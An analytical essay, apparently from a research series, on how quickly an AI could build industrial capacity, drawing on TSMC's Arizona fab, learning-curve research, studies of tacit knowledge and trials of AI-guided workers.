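Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* also reports that fabs in the United States generally take twice as long to build as fabs in Taiwan, so TSMC's slow start in Phoenix was not unique to TSMC. Comparing TSMC with an American chip-maker that built a similar fab in Phoenix at the same time, using its own experienced crews, would help separate the company's part in the delay from the location's.

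Elon Musk's proposed Terafab in Texas may test how quickly a company without much experience can start making chips. Musk aims to make a test chip in mid-2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits that the schedule is very uncertain. He intends to operate the factory independently. Wei says that developing a new process, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". If Terafab met its dates without hiring many people from established chip-makers, that would be strong evidence against the importance of inherited know-how.

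### Did the process transfer well?

Early reports of the Arizona fab's yield were good. In September 2024, five months after the first trial wafers, an anonymous source told Bloomberg that the yield was similar to that of comparable plants in Tainan. In October, Rick Cassidy, the president of TSMC's American division, told a webinar that it was about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese plants, according to a participant quoted by Fortune (2024). TSMC's annual report describes the yields only as "comparable".

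These statements all come from TSMC or people close to it, and none gives the actual yield. A four-point gap is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the chips, because smaller chips have fewer defects on average.

If a Taiwanese plant has a yield of 80%, a plant with the same defect rate making chips 20% smaller in area would have a yield of about 84% (0.8 to the power of 0.8). The four-point lead Cassidy reported could reflect better work in Arizona or just a different mix of products.

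TSMC's internal figures also call for some caution, because five former American employees told Rest of World that engineers sometimes falsified or selected data to please managers and customers. However, TSMC's American customers have since pressed it to open the second fab sooner, which they would be unlikely to do if the first were making poor chips. Chen reports that the first fab was contributing to profits by July 2026. "Comparable" is therefore probably fair, though "higher" is not established.

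TSMC may have transferred its process know-how within months of having machines to run, in which case most of the delay came from equipping the fab. But TSMC sent about half the workforce from Taiwan, so the good yields are evidence that know-how transfers well when the people who have it move too. They do not show that the American trainees had learned the process, or that anyone could have run the fab from documents alone. An AI that could hire such people would still have faced much the same problems as TSMC: too few installers, unfamiliar rules and a dispute over who could do the work.

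TSMC was also already running the process in Taiwan. Wei says that the company always ramps a new process first in a fab close to its researchers, so Taiwan "will always be first". The proposed TSMC fab in Texas would not make 2-nanometre chips until 2031, six years after volume production began in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. Know-how cannot explain all of that gap, since TSMC has yet to build the fab and Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced its companies' overseas plants may be. But Wei's reason for starting in Taiwan suggests that TSMC finds it much harder to run a process far from its engineers while they are still developing it than once it works.

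## Why must factories learn by running, and where is the learning kept?

TSMC starts each new process next to its researchers, so it evidently expects to keep changing the process once it is running. The first units off a new line usually take far more labour than later ones, and much of the improvement comes after planning ends.

If that improvement can come only from production, an AI with excellent plans would still have to wait for it. How often it would have to wait depends on where the learning is kept. A new factory can inherit what an old one learned if the knowledge is in the equipment and records, but it has to find or train people if the knowledge is in the workers.

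### The learning curve

The learning curve relates the cost or labour needed for a unit to the number of units made so far. Its usual form is

c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

Here c(1) is the labour for the first unit, c(n) is the labour for the nth, and b sets how fast the labour falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the labour per unit by 2^(−b). On an "80% curve" this factor is 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the curve continues as follows.

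| Unit | Hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 51 |
| 100 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 11 |

The first 100 units take about 3,270 hours in total, compared with 10,000 if nobody had learned anything. Progress then slows, because each further 20% cut in hours per unit requires the plant to double the number of units it has built. At ten units a month, going from the 20th unit to the 40th takes two months, but going from the 80th to the 160th takes eight.

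*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) traces research on learning by doing to T. P. Wright's 1936 article on the cost of aeroplanes. The economist Kenneth Arrow called it that in 1962, and the usual explanation since then has been that people become more skilled at production by producing. Users also learn, and the cost of maintaining a jet engine may fall to 30% of its original level after a decade in service.

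According to Jovanovic (1995), the gains range from a few percentage points in some tasks that people do alone to tenfold increases in group activities such as assembling airframes. A plant on an 80% curve would have to make nearly 1,300 units to achieve a tenfold improvement.

### Why the curve does not prove that output causes learning

A plant's cumulative output can only go up, so it will correlate with anything else that improves while the plant is running. Jovanovic warns that much of what looks like learning by doing is the result of costly investment. When a firm introduces a new process, it trains the workforce, assigns extra engineers and gets the equipment working. It does most of this at the start, but the benefits last, so on a graph of cost against cumulative output they can look like the result of experience.

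The Liberty ships, standard cargo ships that American yards built during the Second World War, are a textbook case of learning by doing. The labour needed for each ship fell rapidly as the yards built more of them. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used contemporary records in the National Archives to collect data on the yards' investment in physical capital and on the quality of the ships. Including the new capital data changed his estimate of the rate of learning. He also found that the yards had achieved part of the measured productivity gain at the expense of quality. Rougher work reduces the hours needed per ship, so hours alone can't distinguish it from learning.

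An invented example shows how much investment can distort the curve. Suppose that labour per ship depends on both experience and equipment:

c = A × n^(−b) × K^(−g)

K is the amount of equipment, g measures how much it helps, and A is a constant. Suppose that g is 0.5 and that the yard adds 25% more equipment each time its total output doubles. If an economist who has no data on equipment sees an 80% curve, the effect of experience alone is

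2^(−b) = 0.8 × 1.25^0.5 ≈ 0.89

Experience alone therefore gives an 89% curve. With the original equipment, the 100th ship would have taken 48% as many hours as the first, instead of 23%.

Lower costs can also be the cause of higher output rather than the result, since a product that becomes cheaper for some other reason will sell more. Wartime production avoids most of this problem because governments ordered weapons according to the needs of the war. Wartime data also make it easier to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In peacetime, output often grows at a steady percentage rate, so the logarithm of cumulative output rises in a nearly straight line over time, and experience and time explain falling costs equally well. Across American military products in the Second World War, experience and a separate time trend seem to account for roughly equal shares of the fall in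 cost.

A learning curve therefore exaggerates how much a newcomer has to learn by producing. An AI with enough money could buy the better equipment and assign the extra engineers from the first day, and it could adopt whatever the rest of the industry had since discovered. Still, Jovanovic concludes that the many examples, and the even more numerous experimental studies, leave a strong impression that learning by doing matters a lot.

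### Problems that appeared only in use

Learning curves show how fast costs fall, but not what anybody learned. To find out, von Hippel and Tyre traced the faults in two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. Both helped attach chips to circuit boards. The first used a laser to check tiny dots of solder paste. The second, a robot arm with a camera, placed each chip so that every metal leg rested on a dot. An oven then melted the solder.

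The first machine had been in service for 18 months when the study began, and the second for two years. Through interviews, von Hippel and Tyre found 27 problems that users had noticed after installation, that were serious enough to repair, and that someone had diagnosed. The company had known about five beforehand and had put off dealing with them. The other 22 surprised both users and developers.

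The robot's camera, for instance, located each board by the metal patterns on its surface. It worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory. The developers visited and found that it failed on light yellow boards. Factory staff had always known that their boards varied in colour, but the samples they had sent to the laboratory happened to be green. The developers had never asked about other colours, and the staff had no idea the developers would care.

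In another case, the developers knew that the robot would press chips onto solder paste but did not see that this mattered. In the laboratory they used adhesive tape instead, because solder would have brought in costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the chips slipped sideways. The dots of paste were rounded and quite firm, so a leg that landed on the side of a dot slid off.

Von Hippel and Tyre compare finding such faults to a method for making a metal surface flat. An engineer inks a very flat steel block and rubs the new surface against it. The ink marks the high spots, so he does not have to guess where they are. Similarly, a machine and a factory are both complicated, and running the machine in the factory causes a visible problem wherever the two do not fit. In all 22 cases, factory personnel saw the symptom before anyone found the cause.

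Where the machine runs also affects how easily people can diagnose it. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997) finds that different settings contain different clues to a problem and different resources for solving it. A developer who stayed in the laboratory with his green boards could have studied the camera for weeks without finding anything wrong. An AI would be in the same position if its only information came from sensors installed before anyone knew what to look for.

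### How many could a better planner have foreseen?

Somebody had diagnosed every problem, so von Hippel and Tyre could ask where the information needed to prevent each one had been when the developers were designing the machine.

| Where the information was | Problems |
|---|---|
| In the factory, but unknown to the designers | 5 |
| Known to the designers, who did not use it | 10 |
| Nowhere yet: the machine's users created it later | 5 |
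| Nowhere yet: people working on other steps created it later | 2 |

The designers could therefore have foreseen 15 of the 22 surprises in principle, but it would have been hard in practice because a board has many properties besides its colour, such as weight, stiffness and chemical composition. If the machine and the factory each have 200 properties that might matter, there are 40,000 pairs to check, before considering faults that involve three properties. The list also changes with the design. Colour mattered only because the engineers chose to use a camera, and yellow was a problem only with the particular camera and lighting they picked.

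A purely cognitive AI should do better than those designers on the first 15. It could ask the factory hundreds of routine questions about its boards, and somebody would presumably answer the one about colour. It might also have considered how tape differs from paste. We can only guess how many of the ten problems in that group it would have caught, since a chain of cause and effect looks more obvious to someone who knows how it ended.

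The remaining seven are harder, because they resulted from changes people made after the machine was in place. Users of the robot discovered that they had to correct the positions of chips very often. They found a quick way to do it with a command several layers down in a menu, and then asked the developers to make that command easier to reach, a change nobody had wanted before using the machine.

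The laser machine suddenly became unreliable for a different reason. Engineers elsewhere in the process had made the boards' plastic coating slightly thinner to solve an unrelated problem. More of the laser light then passed through the coating and reflected off metal inside the board, so the machine located the surface incorrectly. Von Hippel and Tyre think designers are very unlikely to predict what other people will change. An AI in charge of the factory would at least have known about the thinner coating, but it would still have had to realize that the change could affect the laser machine.

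Some learning by doing is also a choice. Designers can simulate the factory more fully in the laboratory, search systematically for possible faults, hire engineers who have seen similar machines fail, or reuse proven parts. Designers of nuclear power plants spend a great deal on such precautions, but for a machine that handles circuit boards, it may be cheaper to install it and see what breaks. The 22 surprises therefore show how much this company left to be discovered in use, which could be more than it had to.

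Factory staff spotted most of the mismatches that had existed from the start within a month of installation. Users thought of improvements later. This fits the learning curve, in which early gains come fast and later ones slowly, and it suggests that finding the first batch of faults need not take long. In a process with many steps, however, it may take much longer than a month, because a fault in a late step can stay hidden until the earlier steps produce something fit to test it on.

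The study covers only two machines at one company, and it leaves out problems that nobody had yet diagnosed. Those were probably the most obscure, so the share of problems that a designer could have foreseen may be lower than 15 in 22. Kazuhiro Mishina's research on the B-17 bomber gives von Hippel and Tyre some support, because it linked learning more closely to changes in the production process than to the number of aircraft built. If that is generally true, a plant is unlikely to learn much from repeating the same operations unchanged.

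### What the car workers did not keep

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied where a factory keeps what it learns. They used detailed data from a major car-maker's assembly plant, covering hundreds of processes along the production line, to examine how the plant acquired knowledge at each process and how those gains added up across the line. They found that workers were an important channel through which the plant learned, but did not retain most of the knowledge.

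For example, a worker might notice that a door seal keeps getting pinched and report it, and an engineer might then move the clamp that holds the door. The seal would then fit no matter who was on duty. If the worker who noticed the fault left the next day, his replacement would not need to know about it. Levitt and colleagues say their result is consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity, which would produce many such fixes.

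The difference would show if a plant added a second shift of new workers. If the learning stayed with the workers who gained it, the new shift would start at 100 hours a unit, as in the earlier example, even though the first shift was down to 23. If the learning had gone into the clamps, tools and instructions, the new shift would start much closer to 23. The finding that workers did not keep most of the knowledge suggests the second outcome.

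A car plant is a favourable place to find this, because car-makers have had a century to divide assembly into short, standard tasks, and this plant had a system for turning complaints into changes. At Frogmore, Patterson's correction of the thin spots existed only as a skill in his hands, because the mill had no comparable system and no gauge that would have detected what he was doing. One modern plant cannot show what is normal across industry, but it does show that what people learn from experience can be kept outside them, where somebody else can copy it.

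Even a well-run car-maker can lose part of what it learns. Plastic bumpers may come out a slightly different shade from metal panels, even with the same paint formula, so engineers launching a new colour run repeated trials until the two match. The plant keeps the settings that worked, but the results of failed trials tend to end up in old reports, emails and the memory of whoever ran them, so other engineers may repeat those trials at the next launch. Some know-how regarded as tacit probably consists of experimental results that nobody filed where a colleague would look. In Collins's terms, it would be relational tacit knowledge, and better record-keeping would codify it.

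### Do factories forget?

If learning stayed safely in the plant, a pause in production would do little harm. Economists test this by letting old experience count for less than new. In the simplest version, a plant that stops work loses a fixed share d of its experience each month, so that after m months it has

E(m) = E(0) × (1 − d)^m

The effect of a closure depends heavily on d, the share of experience lost each month. If d is 4%, the plant keeps 61% of its experience through a year's closure, and on an 80% learning curve its labour per unit rises by about 17%. If d is 25%, only 3% of the experience survives, and labour per unit roughly triples. A planner could ignore the smaller loss, but would have to treat reopening after the larger one almost as a new start.

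The Liberty shipyards were once a well-known example of rapid forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate of forgetting from primary records and found that it was much smaller than earlier researchers had reported and might well be zero. His data were detailed enough to account for changes in the mix of ships. When a yard switches to an unfamiliar type of ship, each one takes longer to build, and in less detailed data this slowdown looks like forgetting.

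Thompson's result fits the car-plant study, since knowledge built into equipment and procedures persists. But for most of the war the shipyards kept their buildings, their managers and a steady flow of orders, so they provide little evidence of what happens when an industry shuts down for decades and its people retire.

### The F-1 rocket engine

The F-1 engine is the usual example of an industry losing knowledge. Five of these engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The engine's drawings survive, despite a popular story that nobody could build one today because NASA lost them. An article quoted in Slashdot's *How NASA Brought the F-1 Rocket Engine Back To Life* states that all the documentation from Project Apollo, including the engine's design documents, is still on file.

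The documents are incomplete. Engineers wrote them under intense deadline pressure and without computerized design aids. Workers then built each engine by hand, and each has "its own undocumented quirks". The drawings show what the designers asked for, but if a worker had to depart from them to make a part fit, the only complete record of the change may be the engine itself.

NASA's engineers therefore examined surviving F-1s to learn how the engine was designed and how it worked, just as Tupolev's engineers had studied the B-29. *Blast from the Past* reports that they removed gas generators from two engines, one in storage and an almost pristine one at the Smithsonian, for a series of test firings. (A gas generator burns a little of the fuel to drive the pumps that feed the rest of the engine.) On 10 January 2013 they fired one of the generators for 20 seconds.

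The people who did this had not built the original, and they succeeded more than forty years after the first Moon landing. Their success is weaker evidence about manufacturing, because they restored and fired old parts and did not have to make a new engine. The test could have gone just as well if the welding skills needed to build one had been completely lost.

The lack of new F-1 engines does not prove that the know-how is beyond recovery. An engine needs a rocket, a mission and a budget as well as people who can make it, and NASA had moved on to the Space Shuttle. The original development took eight years and cost $1.77 billion in 1991 dollars, according to Day's *A mighty thunderous silence*. A senior study in 1992 recommended bringing the engine back into service, so its members evidently did not think the skills had gone for good, though some of the original builders would still have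 been available then.

### Copying a plant that has already learned

An AI copying a factory could read the factory's records and software directly and have people measure the equipment, as Intel's engineers did. The workers' skills would be much harder to copy. The AI would have to hire those workers, train others or find a machine that made the skills unnecessary.

Because the learning curve flattens, even a partial copy of a plant's experience could be very valuable. Suppose a plant has made 100 units on an 80% curve and its labour per unit has fallen from 100 hours to 23. A new plant that inherited all of that experience would start at about 23 hours. With half of it, the new plant would start at 28 hours, where the old plant was after 50 units. With a tenth, it would start at 48 hours, less than half of what the old plant needed for its first unit.

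In this arithmetic, every piece of experience counts equally, but in practice some pieces matter much more than others. A single lead that was too long stopped a TEA laser from working at all. So a new plant might start close to the old one's performance, or it might produce scrap until somebody found the missing detail.

A copy of the equipment and settings also contains only what the old plant had learned by the time it was copied. In the car plant, people noticed the faults before the knowledge became part of the line, and a copied line would still need someone or something to notice new ones. That may be why the early gain faded at the Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machinery without training.

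Somebody also has to run the first plant. Until its operators and engineers run into problems like the yellow boards and the slipping chips, nobody has a corrected layout or setting to copy. An AI creating a new industry would have to go through that stage at least once, and again whenever it changed the process enough to cause new mismatches. If it had recorded the corrections, it could then pass them easily to every later plant.

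## Can a machine acquire know-how that nobody can write down?

A factory can easily pass on a correction that somebody has noticed and recorded. Patterson could not have recorded how he evened out the paper at Frogmore, because he did not know how he did it. Some philosophers argued that computers would never acquire such skills, because a computer follows explicit rules and a programmer cannot write rules for a skill that nobody can explain. Dreyfus used this argument to rule out driverless cars. Some tasks that people find easy are hard to automate because nobody can say how people do them, a problem the economist David Autor called "Polanyi's paradox".

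The argument assumes that a machine can get a skill only from somebody's description of it. Machine learning has made that assumption false.

### Learning from examples

Suppose a paper mill records its instrument readings every second, along with each adjustment that an experienced operator makes to the air feeds. Engineers could train a neural network on these records. The network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The computer uses the formula to predict what the operator did at each moment, then changes the weights to reduce the error. In one common version, it looks for weights w that minimize

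Σ (aₜ − f(oₜ; w))²

Here oₜ stands for the instrument readings at time t, aₜ is the operator's adjustment, and f(oₜ; w) is the network's prediction. If training goes well, the network also gives good adjustments for readings that were not in the records. Nobody has stated a rule, and the engineers usually cannot find one by looking at the weights. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs call the result "tacit machine knowledge" in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026).

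Language shows how far this method can go. In 2001 Collins thought people could pass on the ability to speak their native language only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models now form acceptable sentences after training largely on text. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins acknowledges "startling improvements in language handling".

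People still disagree about why some skills are hard to describe. Collins thinks people could in principle fully describe bodily skills such as cycling. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that the obstacle is structural, so better recording tools and faster computers would never remove it. The disagreement matters less for factories than one might expect. If the structural view is right, interviews with Patterson would never have produced complete instructions, but instead of instructions, a network needs examples that contain the relevant information.

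Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, had a different reply to Polanyi. He thought solving a problem required only a way to generate candidate solutions and a test to recognize a good one. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems, combine a learned network with an exact check. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) argue that the check only moves the tacit part of the work, because the sense of what is worth trying remains in the network's weights. Some of them work for a company that sells a different kind of memory system, but their argument does not depend on its product. A fab's final test can likewise show that a recipe has failed without showing which setting to change.

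### Do language models have tacit knowledge?

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not explicitly represented anywhere in it but a common internal mechanism makes the system follow it. He set three conditions:

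1. Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
2. Causal systematicity: the same mechanism handles all the cases that share a meaning. Every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, for example, should go through one mechanism, however somebody words it.
3. Syntactic structure: inputs that share a meaning also share some physical property, which sends them to that mechanism.

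Davies thought that neural networks failed the third condition. Their pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns share no identical property. Budding replies that modern language models give words with similar meanings similar internal patterns, and that this similarity is enough to meet the condition.

Budding's main evidence is an experiment on an early language model, GPT-J. Researchers edited its weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city, and the model then gave matching answers to differently worded questions. When the tower was placed in Berlin, the model described a walk there that passed the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had memorized each sentence separately, the edit would have changed only one answer. However, some edits failed to spread to related questions or altered unrelated facts. Budding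 also cites a later study in which edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not locate where the model stores a fact.

Anyone can write down where the Eiffel Tower is, so the experiment is evidence about how a network stores a fact, but it provides little evidence about whether a network can acquire a skill that people cannot describe. The difference between a general mechanism and memorized cases also matters in factories, though, because a network that has only memorized one plant's readings is likely to fail at the next plant.

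Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, are sceptical for a reason that Budding's argument does not address. They hold that experts develop collective tacit knowledge mostly by talking in small closed groups, while language models learn from what people have written. Gravitational-wave physicists, for instance, ignored a professionally written paper partly because of its style and because they had never heard of the journal or the author. Knowledge of a working technique also circulates in speech before people write it down, as it did with the TEA laser's short lead.

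Collins and Thorne tested their view with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch, which doubles the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In 2023 ChatGPT still advised switching when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see the car. It later got this right, and Collins and Thorne presume this was because people had discussed the question online or somebody had corrected the model.

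Collins and Thorne then set the Monty Hall game after an apocalypse and gave it to 20 language models in April 2025. All 20 advised switching, whereas the ten people whose answers they counted all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. They conclude that models seem to get cleverer mainly because humans write down more solutions.

This is thin evidence for such a broad claim, because it comes from one question put to models that are now well over a year old. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, including two that gave no explanation and may have ignored the goat's value. They also expect later models to pass once the question has been discussed in print, so a pass would not count against their claim. A fairer test would use a new, unpublished question each time. They also report an awkward result that they cannot explain. ChatGPT did well on a version, invented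 by Collins, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes.

Their argument also leaves open the possibility that a factory AI could acquire this know-how. They accept that a model could learn from experts' speech, as Collins did during 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, although it would first need the structured training that a physicist gets. They worry about models learning from uncontrolled conversation, because science relies on closed groups to filter out bad ideas. A factory is already a closed group, and its owner could record shift-handover meetings and choose whose conversations to use.

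Under Collins's theory, machines can do a good deal of factory work without joining any community. He distinguishes actions that people can perform by repeating the same movement, such as a salute, from actions that must change with the social setting, such as a greeting. Placing a chip on dots of solder is much closer to the first kind.

### How an AI might obtain each kind

Collins's five kinds of knowledge differ in why the expert has not passed them on, so an AI would need different methods to get them.

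An AI could get much concealed knowledge by asking people or reading internal records. It could ask many more questions than a visiting physicist would have time for, which would help with hosts who answer truthfully but volunteer nothing. Asking fails when people have a reason to keep quiet, as Frogmore's rival shifts did. Workers who expect a machine to replace them have an even stronger reason. The AI might then have to pay them or watch them work, if their employer allows it.

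An AI could address mismatched salience by comparing everything visible at both sites. With cameras in Moscow and Glasgow, it could have listed the differences between the two set-ups, including the length of the thread, and asked about each one. Records are less reliable because people leave out what they take for granted. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of NotCo, a food company whose AI system, Giuseppe, proposes plant-based versions of animal products. One of its early milk recipes included dill, which turned the milk green. NotCo had chefs make and taste the recipes and fed their judgements back into the system. By 2021, more than 20 chefs and food scientists were testing over 100 recipes a month. Such mistakes do little harm in a kitchen, but a similar omission at a chemical plant could be dangerous.

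The AI needs a demonstration and the right sensors to acquire ostensive knowledge. A close-up camera might have captured the band of grease that a Glasgow physicist learned to judge by eye. A film of Patterson would have shown a man reading a book with his hand on a reel, so the AI would also have needed a sensor for what his fingers felt.

A robot can learn to imitate a demonstration by the training method described for the paper mill, with camera images and joint positions as the readings and the demonstrator's movements as the actions. This often fails because a small error puts the robot in a position that a skilled demonstrator never gets into, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover. If the robot has a 2% chance of such an error each second, only about 30% of one-minute attempts succeed. If demonstrators add enough examples of recovery for the robot to correct nine in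 ten of these errors, about 89% succeed. Records of mistakes are therefore valuable, but factories often lose them, as the car plant did with its failed paint trials.

By comparing many sites, an AI might find some of the knowledge that people don't realize they have. Suppose ten laboratories build the same laser and five succeed. The AI looks for habits that the five successful laboratories share and the others lack. If each laboratory adopts an irrelevant yes-or-no habit as if by tossing a coin, that habit has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the pattern of success exactly. Among 5,000 such habits, about five would match by luck, and the AI would need experiments to distinguish them from the real cause. With 20 laboratories, the expected number of lucky matches falls to about 0.005.

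This search fails if nobody records the important habit or if every site has it. Intel's Copy Exactly policy makes the second problem worse, because if all its fabs fit hoses of the same length, nobody can tell from their records that the length matters.

Collins's last kind, uncognized or uncognizable knowledge, seems hardest for a machine because it depends on belonging to a community. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, such as which papers won prizes and which pieces of code a project accepted. They predicted the judgements in two ways. One used only explicit criteria, which a program or a language model could check. The other trained a model directly on the texts and judgements. They then calculated

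articulability gap = performance of the trained model − performance of the stated criteria

The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The share they missed tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement (a correlation of 0.46), which would be expected if part of the standard belonged to a community.

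A model learned everything in the gap from recorded judgements alone, without joining the community that made them. This weakens the case that people can acquire such standards only through social life, though it does not show how much the model missed. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge, and they studied texts, not factory products. A bakery that recorded which loaves its customers accepted might train a model in the same way, but it would have to keep recording as tastes changed.

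### What factories record, and who owns it

Factories commonly log machine settings, sensor readings, test results and repairs. They are less likely to log the smell of an overheating motor, how hard a fitter pressed on a part, or the workaround a night shift uses when a valve sticks. Extra sensors can fill some of these gaps, as vibration monitors did for bearings.

*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) describes company knowledge as scattered across software, employees' heads and documents written for people. These documents often make it hard for an AI to trace why somebody made a decision, and they can differ greatly from what workers do. An AI trained on the official procedure could therefore learn a process that workers don't follow.

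Even a complete log of settings and results can be misleading if the operator is good. Let d be the error in the paper's thickness that would occur without him, u his adjustment to the air feeds, and k the effect of each unit of adjustment. The thickness error in the finished paper is

x = d + k × u

A perfect operator sets the air feeds, u, to −d/k, which cancels the disturbance d and keeps the thickness error x at zero. In the log, the feeds move constantly while the thickness stays the same, so the feeds appear to have no effect. To learn the skill, the AI would have to measure d before the correction, as Patterson did by touch, or move the feeds itself and see what changed.

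Better records also cost money, and the people who would pay for them may not benefit. A team launching one car model has little reason to spend its budget on data that would help a later launch with its own budget and team. Some of the data also belongs to other companies, so a plant may need details of the plastic from its supplier to predict how a bumper will take paint. Firms guard what they own, as TSMC did when it barred staff from uploading documents to Google. An AI that owned a whole supply chain could pool the chain's records, but an outsider would have to buy access or start collecting data itself.

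### Copying a trained model

Once a network has learned a skill, its owner can copy the network as quickly as any other file. Chatterji and colleagues point out that machine knowledge is expensive to create but cheap to transfer, whereas human tacit knowledge usually spreads slowly through personal contact. If a network could do a paper-maker's job, the skill's spread would be limited by the supply of sensors and machines to run the network on, rather than by the years it takes to train people.

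NotCo is already trying to sell what Giuseppe has learned. In 2022 it raised $70 million for a business that lets other companies use the system, and in 2025 it announced a partnership with the chocolate maker Barry Callebaut. The announcement is not evidence that the skill has transferred, and Barry Callebaut is contributing a century of its own experience with chocolate. Chatterji is also OpenAI's chief economist, though he says the company did not support the paper.

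A network copied to a new site may fail there because it learned to rely on an incidental feature of the old one. Budding describes an image classifier that seemed to recognize horses but relied on a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training data. A network that inspects circuit boards could similarly come to rely on the lamp above one production line.

Marx and colleagues discuss a company that uses AI to find paint defects on car parts and has thousands of labelled examples. They propose letting the AI work alone on familiar parts and having a person check its decisions on new ones. The proposal is based on a case they observed, and they did not test it.

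The time needed to test a copy depends on how fast the plant produces. If a copy makes no errors in N independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/N. Showing that it makes fewer than one error per 1,000 units therefore takes about 3,000 units without an error. A line that makes one unit a minute would produce that many in 50 hours. A shipyard that launches one ship a week would need nearly 58 years, so it would have to test individual welds instead.

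The people who could spot a copy's errors may lose their skill. Chuma and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who had routinely used AI in colonoscopies for a few months. When they then worked without it, they found fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, than they had before. Marx and colleagues suggest that companies should occasionally hand automated tasks back to workers, even if this is less efficient, so that somebody can still take over when the AI cannot handle a part.

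## Can an AI guide inexperienced workers through skilled tasks?

Where no robot can carry out a skill that a network has learned, a purely cognitive AI could direct people instead. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, suggests that manual workers wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI follow their work and advise each of them in real time. The note calls this AI-directed human labour and predicts that it will come before fully automated factories because it doesn't require better robots. It tentatively estimates that this approach, together with better management and extra workers, might raise physical output about tenfold.

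If an AI knew a job and could tell a beginner what to do at every moment, the beginner would not need to know the job. Whether this can work depends on how much of a skill an AI can pick up through a camera and pass on through speech or a display.

### What a camera and a voice can convey

An AI can easily tell a worker which step comes next or what number to enter, since either fits in a sentence. It can also point out visible mistakes. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, a system for cleanrooms, the dust-free rooms where people make chips and other tiny devices. The user wears goggles that film the work, track hands and eyes, and display instructions over the scene. One language model describes each image, a second works out which step the user has reached, and a third compares the user's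 actions with the written procedure. When a user set an etching machine to 100 watts for 10 seconds, APEX warned that the procedure required 50 watts for 30 seconds.

Lin and colleagues tested APEX on four serious etching errors, including wrong settings and opening the chamber too early. It recognized them with an average accuracy of 96%. That may not be enough for a long process. Suppose a beginner gets 5% of steps wrong and the AI catches 96% of those mistakes in time. One step in 500 would still go wrong, so a process of 500 such steps would succeed about 37% of the time, compared with almost never without guidance.

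Grip and force are harder to convey because a camera does not measure them. Even an AI that knew the right pressure would have to explain it to somebody who had no feel for it. Timing is a problem when the action is quick. The image has to reach the AI, the AI has to analyse it, and the worker has to hear the advice and react. If this takes two seconds, the AI can stop a worker from etching a wafer for too long, but it can't stop his hand from slipping and can only help him do better next time.

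A suitable tool can remove some of these difficulties. A torque wrench, for instance, measures how hard a worker is turning a bolt, so the worker does not have to judge it by feel. *Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025) tested one linked to an augmented-reality display, which overlays instructions on the user's view. People finished in 5 minutes 39 seconds on average, faster than with the conventional method, and made far fewer errors. The study counted choosing the wrong bolt, tightening bolts in the wrong order and entering the wrong torque as errors. The display therefore helped with the parts of the job that are easy to put into words, and the wrench measured the force, but nobody in the sapphire experiment had such a tool for greasing the thread.

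A camera worn by the worker may also point the wrong way. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes simulated emergencies in which ambulance crews wore smart glasses and physicians guided them remotely. Communication broke down less often than by radio, but the calls took longer than phone calls. The crew and the physician shared a view of the scene only about 56% of the time, and the physicians missed things as a result. An AI might do better with several fixed cameras or a direct connection to the machines. Lin and colleagues recommend such a connection because APEX can read a machine's display only when the user looks at it.

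### Measured trials in assembly

Most trials in assembly and maintenance have used augmented reality, often with instructions prepared in advance. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026), a review, finds that in several controlled studies, people took less time and made fewer errors with such guidance than with instructions on paper or a screen. In training for procedural skills, the average benefit was 0.73 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee would do better than about 77% of the comparison group. But most of the studies were small and took place in laboratories. Few measured whether people retained the skill, whether they could do a different task, or whether a whole production line became more productive.

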